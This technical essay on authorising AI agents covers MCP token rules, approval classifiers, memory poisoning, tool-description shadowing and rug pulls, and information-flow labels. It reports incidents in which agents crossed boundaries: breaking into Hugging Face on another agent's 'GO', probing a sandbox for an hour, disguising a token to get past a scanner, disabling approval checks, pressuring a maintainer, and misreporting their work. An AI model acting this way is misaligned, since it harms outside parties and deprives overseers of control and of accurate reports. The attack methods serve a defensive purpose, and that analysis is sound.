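Delegated tokens represent T less well. A scope such as "invoices:read" describes a kind of action, but the director's request covered only this month's unpaid invoices. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry finer details, such as a payee and an amount, but somebody has to supply them. South and colleagues consider limits in natural language too imprecise to enforce by themselves. They suggest that a model translate the user's wishes into formal limits on resources such as files and databases, and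 that the user then review those limits. They leave the reliability of that translation to future work, and warn that users who face frequent approval requests tend to grant them without reading them.

Delegation is harder to verify when it passes through several agents. OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and delegates to one client, which calls one service. If the assistant asks a second agent to match invoices to orders, and that agent calls the ledger, the ledger needs proof of every step back to the clerk. *AI Identity* (2026) found no widely deployed token format that provides this proof. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes how a permitted call can also return something that nobody considered when approving it, such as access to a shared folder.

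### What MCP requires

Many agents reach their tools through MCP, whose maintainers have been adding identity rules since its first version in November 2024. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not follow the newer ones.

The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol added its first authorisation framework, based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In June 2025, the maintainers classed tool servers as OAuth resource servers and required clients to state which server each token is for. According to the changelog, this was to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. The June version also added a page of security advice, *Security Best Practices* (Model Context Protocol, 2025), which called token passthrough an anti-pattern.

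The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol let clients request permissions in stages, according to its changelog. A client can start with a token for reading invoices, and if it later tries to make a payment, the server refuses and specifies the extra permission required. This is the closest the protocol comes to enforcing T. It depends on servers to specify which permissions each request requires. If a server doesn't, the specification for that version directs the client to request every permission the server lists.

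The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to check which authorisation server sent a response whenever the response names one, and forbids them to reuse their credentials with a different authorisation server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server to reject any token that was not issued for it, and forbids it to pass a client's token on to another service. A tool server that calls the ledger therefore needs a separate token from the ledger's own authorisation server.

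The protocol also addresses a confused deputy problem that arises when many clients share one identity. Some tool servers act as a proxy for an outside service and use a single client ID there for every agent. When a user first approves access, the outside service records the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker can register a new client with the proxy, with the attacker's own address for replies, and send the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the proxy's authorisation code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for access as that user. The proxy must therefore get the user's consent for each client separately.

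Since protocol-level sessions were removed in July 2026, a server that has to remember something between calls, such as an unfinished batch of payments, issues a reference that the agent sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Anyone who guesses or copies the reference could try to use it. The official advice, which applies Quarkslab's repair to tool servers, is to store the batch under both the reference and the user's identity, and to take that identity from the verified token.

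Even a server that follows all these rules can give the clerk the director's powers. The rules require a separate token for the ledger, but they don't specify whose authority that token must carry. The tool server could check the clerk's token correctly and then use one service account to call the ledger for every user.

Authorisation is also still optional in MCP (WorkOS, 2026). Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate directly with the client take their credentials from the environment, and these can easily be a single key with broad access. WorkOS, which sells login software, adds that many remote servers still omit the audience check.

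The best available measurement supports the concern about older servers. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28*, a Fudan University study published in May 2026 found 7,973 remote MCP servers, of which 3,233 (41%) offered their tools without any authentication, though some of those may provide only public information. The researchers also examined 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one flaw. Most had problems with dynamic client registration, the automatic enrolment of unknown clients. The July version of the MCP specification discourages this method but keeps it for compatibility, and the maintainers' policy guarantees at least twelve months before they remove a deprecated feature.

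Large organisations can now use a Model Context Protocol extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. The employee logs in once through the company's identity provider, which issues a signed statement that the client exchanges for an access token at each tool server. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that the extension is stable, that Okta is the first identity provider to support it, and that Anthropic has built it into Claude. Administrators decide which servers employees can use, and access follows each employee's groups and roles, so the clerk and the director would receive different tokens. But those tokens reflect what each person may do in general, so when the director asks only for a list of unpaid invoices, the assistant may still hold a token that can pay them.

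## Agents that judge their own permission to act

A finance director might ask an assistant for a list of unpaid invoices when the assistant holds a token that can also pay them. The bank will accept a payment made with that token, so whether the assistant pays depends on how it interprets the request. It might infer that the director wants to clear the backlog and would welcome the payments. The same component then both proposes a payment and decides that it is allowed to make it.

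The model judges whether it has permission to act based on the text in its context. Suppose a supplier writes in an email that the director has already approved all its invoices for the week. A model that never follows instructions in emails could still accept this claim as true. It would be treating the email as information, as the firm intends, and would then decide to pay through its own reasoning.

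A judgement about permission therefore deserves no more trust than the least trusted text that could have changed it. If t(x) is the trust that a text x deserves, and the judgement depends on texts x₁ to xₙ, then

t(judgement) ≤ min(t(x₁), …, t(xₙ))

This limits what the firm can rely on, even if the assistant judges nearly every email correctly. Outsiders may still influence which payments it thinks the director has approved.

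An agent can also mistake another agent's message for permission to act. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but noted in its reasoning that its task did not cover this, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board the agents shared, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took the message as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

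### Deciding and enforcing

Deciding whether an action is permitted is a different job from stopping it. The enforcement point is the component that can stop an action, rather than only advise against it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes the model as a proposer "rather than the last writer to the world", with a small program outside the model that permits or blocks each action.

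An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives an example from procurement. An agent proposes to approve an invoice for $1.2 million, and the program blocks the request before it reaches the bank because the amount is over a $50,000 limit. The program doesn't have to work out whether somebody deceived the agent, because it would block the request either way.

Enforcement outside the model still depends on someone writing the right conditions. Koomullil tested a checker of this kind on file operations in a sandbox. It blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden command patterns, and it blocked no legitimate deletions. The 67% was below the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance. The other unsafe actions got through because the conditions did not cover them.

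A correct decision can also come too late to enforce. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI meant it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert.

Developers have several places to put the decision. For each of them, it helps to ask what the agent can influence.

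| Arrangement | In the accounts assistant | What the agent can influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rule in the prompt | The standing instructions tell it to pay only accounts in the ledger | The whole decision, since the agent interprets the rule and chooses whether to follow it |
| A check within the agent's reach | The harness compares the account with a list that the assistant can edit | The check's settings or the data it uses |
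| A separate model that approves actions | A second model reads each proposed payment | The wording of the proposal, and whatever else the second model reads |
| A human who approves actions | A clerk clicks "approve" or "reject" | What the clerk sees, and how often the clerk has to decide |

### Rules in the prompt

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that broke a rule in its prompt during internal use. The model, built to work alone for very long periods, was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its prompt told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

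OpenAI had assumed that its instruction would outrank a file the model read. A sandbox should also have prevented the upload. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness and found one. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it in record-setting entries.

The rule probably had less effect because the task was long. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions the longer they worked, and that training them on this helped.

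Prompts do have a large effect on behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and harness of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this came from the prompt. A clear rule about new bank accounts would be worth writing for the accounts assistant, but it shouldn't be the only protection.

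### Checks within the agent's reach

A check in ordinary code can fail when it takes one of its settings from the agent. NIST's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* describes such a flaw in Codex CLI. The sandbox was meant to let commands write only inside the folder where the user started the session. But in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, it could instead allow writes inside the working directory that the model proposed for a command.

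Suppose a user started Codex in a folder called "invoices", and the model proposed a command with the user's whole home directory as its working directory. The sandbox would then allow the command to write anywhere in the home directory. The sandbox enforced its boundary as designed, but the model's output determined where that boundary was. The model could cause this unintentionally, through an ordinary mistake about the folder.

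The flaw allowed Codex to write files and run commands wherever its process had permission, though the separate restriction on network access still held. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10. Version 0.39.0 sets the boundary based on the folder where the user started the session. Quarkslab made a similar repair to its medical assistant by taking the patient number from the login instead of the model.

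An agent can also get around a check by changing the check's input. In a second case, OpenAI's long-running model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. It had no access to the scanner's settings, but the refusal gave it enough information to try again.

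Sometimes an agent can start a copy of itself without approval checks. When OpenAI replayed some earlier tasks after improving its safeguards, in one of them the model launched a second Codex session with the checks switched off, though the task did not require it. OpenAI judged the case to be of low severity, but if an agent can restart its harness with weaker settings, the harness cannot reliably enforce the stricter ones.

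### A second model as the approver

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required users to approve every file change and command. Its auto mode leaves most of these decisions to a classifier, a second model that reads a proposed action and allows or blocks it. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on the agent's actions. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model evaluates that action again, this time reasoning at length. Anthropic measured how often the check wrongly allowed actions and how often it wrongly blocked them.

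| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the needless interruptions, but it more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. The second row covers only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

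In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier is a second model with the same problem as the first, because it has to infer what the task needs, T, from the same vague request.

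Anthropic also found that the agent's explanations could persuade the classifier, so it hides them from the classifier, along with the results of tool calls. The O'Reilly article objects that any second model brings back the original weakness. The same kind of failure is still possible, since text can still influence the classifier's verdict. But how often it happens also matters, and restricting what the classifier reads gives an attacker fewer ways to influence it.

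An outside test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old branches or cancelling a job. The requests led to 253 actions, and 142 were classed as dangerous. Auto mode allowed 115 of the dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones.

The reported figures imply that 51 of the 115 dangerous actions never reached the classifier. To save time, Claude Code allows some actions without consulting it, including edits to files inside the project, so the classifier does not provide what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. It missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it. Another Claude model did most of the labelling, with some human verification, and the requests were much vaguer than those in ordinary work. The 70.3% miss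 rate is therefore a poor estimate of everyday risk, but it shows how sharply the rate can rise when the user's wishes are unclear.

Anthropic has since improved the classifier. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, attacked the classifier with artificial cases. Anthropic's changes then cut the miss rate on those cases from 12% to 7%, partly by giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository was public.

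In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Little of that result can be due to the classifier, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the same models without any safeguards. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and Nasr and colleagues showed that attacks tailored to a defence can succeed far more often than a fixed set.

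### People as approvers

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic, whose earlier post gave 93%. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts concern routine commands. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read a plan and click through a prompt. (People also reject plans because they dislike the approach, so the gap is not purely a matter of attention.)

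Anthropic tested users' attention to approval prompts by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline called approval fatigue.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would probably add little, because the testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Together, they would have blocked 89.6%.

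The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that auto mode beats manual approval. Its evidence from real use also favors auto mode. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work.

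Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off, so a firm that requires approval for every action may end up with no approval step. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used that setting or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with its data if the reviews are rare and careful. In the accounts assistant example, a clerk who confirms two bank account changes a month can telephone each supplier, but one who confirms 200 payments a day will probably approve the fraudulent one with the rest.

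### Boundaries that agents crossed in 2026

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes without general internet access and expected agents on separate tasks to work independently. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. From May onwards, agents used this service to leave messages for one another and to send requests to the internet.

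OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after an outage. The people in charge did not know that another team had seen the message board and the internet access in late May. Within days of the rebuild, agents had restored both. Some then looked for answers to their test on outside services and broke into Hugging Face's systems. At first only information crossed the boundary, and through it agents on unrelated tasks received each other's discoveries and, eventually, stolen credentials.

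The agents' judgements about permission varied widely. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because the goal required it. Others saw the same message board, called the activity unethical and declined to take part. Their refusals did not protect Hugging Face, because the attack needed only some of the agents to go ahead.

OpenAI had not applied its production safeguards to these tests. It says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it reached this finding in retrospect, using a monitor it had improved with knowledge of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of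 May and June comes mainly from OpenAI's own investigation.

Later the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found unsanctioned behaviour in one of its own security tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people or organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

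AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so no agent escaped a sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The boundary was the scope of the exercise, which AISI assumed the models would respect. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

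The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Human review worked in this case, perhaps because the maintainer was examining an unexpected contribution from a stranger rather than one of many routine prompts. AISI acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and concludes that containment should not depend on a model keeping itself within bounds.

Difficult tasks seem to have contributed to both incidents. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board had never been solved by any of its models. At AISI, an error in some prompts led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But in other AISI runs, the agent had everything it needed and still broke the rules. AISI also can't yet tell when the agents understood that their targets were real. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may reason correctly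 from its instructions and still harm someone.

Scope problems also stopped a commercial release. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The boundary here was the scope the user had authorised, and the model misjudged it. The inaccurate accounts made this worse, because users who check the work afterwards often rely on the agent's report.

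Newer models are not reliably better at staying within their authorised scope. OpenAI says its released GPT-6 Astra does this better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the planned successor fell short. Mint also notes that AISI found the released Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, so a model can evidently improve on one measure of scope and get worse on another.

### The case for judgement

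Agents need some freedom to judge what they may do, because fixed rules block a lot of useful work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that if an agent has to ask before every command, nobody can give it a large task and walk away. A sandbox avoids these approval requests, but someone has to configure it for each new capability, and tasks that need the network don't work inside it. Anthropic reports that teams and companies that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes per user, though the most active users may also have been the most likely to adopt it.

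OpenAI faced the same trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become less likely to stop before a task was complete, a tendency known as "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, finds it difficult to balance keeping a model within scope against having it push through obstacles. A model can have trouble telling a denied permission from a missing file, since both prevent it from finishing.

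Some decisions can't be made by a fixed rule. The O'Reilly article gives the example of deciding whether an email is a scam, and recommends leaving such decisions to the model while limiting the harm a mistake can do. The model's judgement can also catch problems that a rule would let through. For example, an £800 invoice from a known supplier passes every check on payee and amount, but the assistant might notice that it bills for goods the firm returned.

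This suggests letting the agent's judgement remove actions from the permitted set but never add to it. If J is the set of actions that the agent considers acceptable, the rule from the previous section becomes

permitted actions = C ∩ A ∩ T ∩ J

An email that distorts J can then cause the assistant to refuse a proper payment or to make a payment that the other limits already allow, but it can't raise the clerk's limit or add an account to the ledger.

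The formula works only if something other than the agent establishes T. For invoices, ordinary code can check the payee, the amount and the purchase order. But a general coding agent may summarise a file, write a program and query company data in one session, and nobody can list its legitimate actions in advance. The developer then has to rely on the agent's judgement in place of T, and can only limit the harm from its mistakes. Claude Code edits project files without asking partly because version control (software that keeps earlier versions) lets the user undo the changes. A bank transfer is much harder to undo, so an accounts assistant has less room for judgement than a coding agent, even if the same model runs both.

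## Memory, tool descriptions and messages from other agents

A supplier's claim can influence a payment weeks after the accounts assistant processed the email containing it. The assistant may have saved the claim as a note, or a second agent may have repeated it in a report. By then the email is no longer in the context, and the assistant treats the claim as something the firm already knows.

Violations through memory, tool descriptions and messages from other agents follow the same path. Text enters from a source that deserves little trust. An agent or a piece of software stores or restates it without its provenance, the record of where it came from and what influenced it. A later step treats the result as the system's own knowledge and acts on it. Each step can look reasonable on its own.

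### How a claim loses its origin

Suppose a supplier called Acme writes, "Your finance team has confirmed our new account, ending 4417." At the end of the session, the assistant summarizes its work in notes, including "Acme: new account ending 4417, confirmed." The assistant could have written the same note if the finance director had checked the account by telephone and told it so.

If the supplier's email and the director's message produce the same note, nobody can tell from the note alone which one it came from. A check that reads only the note gives the same result in both cases, so it has to accept both or reject both, however sophisticated it is.

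Summaries tend to lose the sender of a message because they are meant to be short and the sender is easy to leave out. The same can happen within a session when the harness replaces a long context with a shorter version. Software could store a label naming the sender with each note, though adding labels to the notes a firm already has would take a lot of work. The label should come from the mail system, because a model that chose it after reading the email could get it wrong for the same reason it wrote "confirmed".

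Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, calls the general pattern trust inheritance, in which a later component accepts an earlier one's output without independently checking it. The paper sorts 41 risk patterns by mechanism. In one recurring failure, a model uses indirect cues to guess what someone wants, and later steps treat the guess as an authorised plan. Schwarz recommends treating any decoded or transformed text as untrusted until something has reclassified it, and checking it again before it becomes a plan, a tool call or a memory.

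Schwarz tested three commercial models and one small local model in text-only sessions in August and September 2025, and never executed their output. The experiments therefore show that the models produced plans and code they should have withheld, but they don't show an agent using these to do harm. Newer models may score differently, but the diagnosis should stay relevant for longer because it concerns how developers connect components.

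Trust inheritance also occurs in ordinary code. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), a round-up for The Next Web, describes four attacks on agents that researchers published within about ten days in July. In one, the company Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could start tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, by forging a click. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension didn't check this, so it passed on the script's click as the user's request.

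The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) adds that a forged click could start only nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's email, documents or calendar. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but those who had switched on "Act without asking" did not. Anthropic had not released a fix by 14 July. Manifold's proposed repair takes one line of code because the browser had recorded where the click came from, whereas the note about Acme's account has no record of its origin.

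### From a supplier's email to a payment

Memory carries information from one session to the next. In a typical design, the harness searches the stored notes for anything relevant to a new request and puts the results in the context before the model starts work. When the session ends, a further step selects what to save.

Suppose that on 2 March a clerk asks the accounts assistant to summarise the day's supplier mail. The assistant reads Acme's message and the harness saves the note about the new account. No payment check runs because the assistant pays nothing. On 27 March, another clerk asks it to pay Acme's latest invoice, and the harness retrieves the note because the note mentions Acme. The model now has a confirmed account number from the firm's own notes, with nothing to show that it came from an email, and it proposes a payment to the account ending 4417.

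A harness that compares the account with the ledger will still stop this payment, but it won't stop every use of a poisoned note. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that says the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent that saves the preference might leak every invoice from then on.

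Yang and colleagues, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, measured how far one piece of hostile text can reach. They ran agents through sequences of ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and added the text only once, to a single tool result in the first task. Each task had a fresh context, so the text could reach later tasks only through memory. They repeated this with five open-source memory systems.

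The main test used 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The last column of the table shows the results after a second model improved the attacker's wording, using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs.

| Memory system | Runs that stored some form of the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Runs in which a later session carried out the attacker's aim | The same, with improved wording |
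| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, so most of the difference between them arose after storage. A-MEM searches its notes on whole sessions, and the attacker's text usually came back with them. Graphiti keeps a full record but gives the agent short facts extracted from it. In one banking run, the record contained the attacker's text word for word, but the facts Graphiti returned did not include it.

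Retrieving the text did not always lead the agent to act on it. The share of later sessions affected is

P(retrieved) × P(acted on | retrieved)

For A-MEM, the share of affected sessions is 0.898 × 0.234, or about 21%. The improved wording barely changed how often A-MEM retrieved the text, but it raised the second factor to 0.471 and the share of affected sessions to 44%. Better training can reduce the second factor, but an attacker can raise it by rewriting the text.

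The text also spread within memory. An agent that followed it could save a new note about what it had done, and that note looked like established practice. Depending on the system, these later notes appeared in 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved any poisoned content, and in 37% to 63% with the improved wording. A firm that deletes Acme's original note may therefore leave other notes that repeat it.

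A memory full of ordinary material weakened the attack. When about 48 harmless conversations preceded a sequence of tasks, the improved text affected at most 5.3% of later sessions in any system, and none in Letta. But with Memora, at least one later session still went wrong in 45% of runs. The researchers did not evaluate defences, and every run began with the agent already exposed to the hostile text.

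A false memory is harder for the user to correct when the agent saves it without telling them. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if one email made the agent save a false memory, the agent's reply did not reveal this, and the memory changed its behaviour in a later session. They trained a model to write such emails by testing its attempts on a copy of a typical agent. In 56 test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built on Claude Code's software with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

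In one case, the false memory was that the user's daily bank transfer limit had gone up to $10,000. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) notes that the tests started after the email had reached the inbox, so they don't show whether a spam filter would have caught it. The headline success rates also come from agents working in the background, and success was generally lower when the user was there to see the reply.

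Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, got a very different result with Sonnet 4.6. They used one reusable template to plant false memories through documents. On Sonnet, it worked for only 15 of 200 memories meant to change an agent's actions. On GPT-5.5, their attack planted memories in up to 99.8% of cases. The two studies gave Sonnet different tools and tasks, so the gap has several possible causes. One is that Zhang and colleagues' trained attacker wrote a new email for each case, which would fit Nasr and colleagues' findings on tailored attacks.

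The delay also makes these attacks harder to catch in testing. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some shifted the agent's behaviour gradually, and others waited for a trigger. An evaluation that examined one step at a time could miss both kinds, because the harm appeared only in later interactions. A tester who gave the accounts assistant Acme's email and watched it for an hour would see it summarise the email correctly.

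### Tool descriptions that change after approval

To call a tool, a model needs a description of what the tool does and what inputs it takes. The harness gets this description from the tool server and places it in the context as text. Whoever runs the server can therefore write text that the model reads before it makes any call, even if it never uses the tool.

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in an email, because the model can read an email without obeying it. But the model has to follow some of the instructions in a tool description to know when and how to call the tool, and a hostile addition can look like one more usage note. Under the March 2025 MCP specification (copy hosted by Glama, 2025), developers should treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

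On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification*, which reports two experiments with Cursor, a popular coding agent. In one, the researchers connected Cursor to a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained hidden instructions, and when the user asked for a sum, the agent read a private login key and a file of credentials and sent them to the tool's server as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window did not show the key.

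In the other experiment, Cursor was connected to a trusted server for sending email and a malicious one that again offered an addition tool. The addition tool's description included a false rule about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, it sent the message to the attacker instead. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The agent doesn't have to call the malicious tool, so a log of tool calls would show only the trusted one.

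The accounts assistant would be exposed in the same way if the firm connected it to an outside currency converter. Whoever wrote the converter's description could include an instruction that payments to foreign suppliers must go through a certain account. That instruction would be in the model's context even when it handled invoices in pounds, which need no conversion.

Reviewing a description before connecting a server helps only while the description stays the same. A server can send a harmless description when the user approves it and a different one later, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. PolicyLayer, a vendor of MCP security products, summarises a demonstration in which a server offered a fact of the day. The second time the user launched it, the server supplied a new description with instructions for the agent to forward the user's WhatsApp history through a separate, legitimate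 WhatsApp server.

Invariant Labs recommends pinning tool descriptions. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a hash of its description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Before each later use, the client hashes the description again and refuses the tool if the hash has changed. This check is independent because the server cannot alter the stored hash. However, a description that was hostile from the start passes every comparison, and pinning does not restrict the results the tool returns. Honest servers also update their descriptions, and users who have to approve each update may stop reading them.

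MCP has left most of this to the client. Earlier versions let servers notify clients when their tools changed, but the notice only prompts the client to fetch the new list, and a malicious server has no reason to send it. *MCP rug-pull attack worries mount* (Mello, 2026) quotes the security researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani, who warned in April that the specification allows tools to change after approval without notification or renewed consent.

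In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server's tool list no longer varies between connections. A server that follows this rule cannot show a harmless list to a security reviewer and a hostile one to the accounts assistant at the same time. However, it can still change a tool's description for everyone later. A firm that wants a fresh review after each change needs a client that pins the approved descriptions.

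### Messages from other agents

The firm might add a second agent that matches invoices to purchase orders, so that the assistant pays only those that match. Suppose Acme sends an invoice for £3,000 more than the order, with a line saying that the firm's buyer agreed to the increase. The matching agent treats this as true and reports, "Matches the order as amended. Approved." The assistant receives this conclusion without the line from Acme that it was based on.

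The assistant has some reason to accept the report. The firm set up both agents, and delegating the work saves no effort if the assistant repeats it. The assistant may not even have access to the original invoice. But according to Jing and colleagues, isolation between agents starts to fail when they treat each other's messages as trusted reasoning by default. Authenticating the message wouldn't help, because the matching agent did write it.

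Agents can also forward a message, summarise it or save it in shared memory, so one mistake can reach many other agents. In a simple model, each affected agent passes the message to m others, and each of those accepts it with probability q. Each affected agent then affects mq others on average, and the message keeps spreading if mq is above 1. With q = 0.3, a message tends to die out if each affected agent reaches two others (mq = 0.6) and to spread if each reaches five (mq = 1.5). Real agents don't accept messages independently, but the model shows why Jing and colleagues emphasise the network's structure. Shared memory and folders used by several coding agents make m large.

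*MemPoison* (2026) compares messages from other agents with other ways of planting a false memory. Without defences, the ten agents in the study gave correct results on clean tests 91% to 97% of the time, but poisoned entries corrupted 55% to 67% of the attacked cases. Entries from other agents or tools corrupted results more often than entries from users. The study also found that memories that store summaries or separate facts were less vulnerable than those that keep text intact. However, summarising can also hide the origin of any poisoned content that remains.

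These results cover one transfer, from a message into an agent's memory, and don't show how far a false claim would spread through a chain of agents. Messages between agents can also keep a longer attack going. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used their shared message board to coordinate the break-in at Hugging Face over several days.

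Jing and colleagues point out that recovery is harder in such a system than with a single agent. If the matching agent's report turns out to be wrong, the firm can delete it, but must also find every agent that read it and every note those agents wrote afterwards.

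## Designs that enforce the boundary outside the model

Comparing each account number with the ledger stops a payment to Acme's new account because somebody wrote a check for that particular mistake. To catch mistakes that nobody listed, the software around the model has to know where each piece of data came from and use that knowledge whenever the model proposes an action. This takes four things, and a retrofit has to add whichever of them are missing:

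- Software outside the model labels data as it enters the system.
- The labels pass to everything made from that data, including summaries and saved notes.
- Every tool that can do harm has a policy stating which labels it accepts.
- Every call goes through one enforcement point, and the agent can edit neither the labels nor the policies.

### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning described the underlying method, information-flow control, for ordinary programs in 1976. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how it applies to agents. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which says whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which says how secret it is. Anything made from several inputs takes the lowest trust and the highest secrecy among them. If z comes from x and y, then

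trust(z) = min(trust(x), trust(y))

secrecy(z) = max(secrecy(x), secrecy(y))

The confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers. A result that draws on two sources may then go only to people on both lists. For example, if the director and the clerk may read an invoice, and the director and the personnel manager may read the payroll, only the director may read a summary of both.

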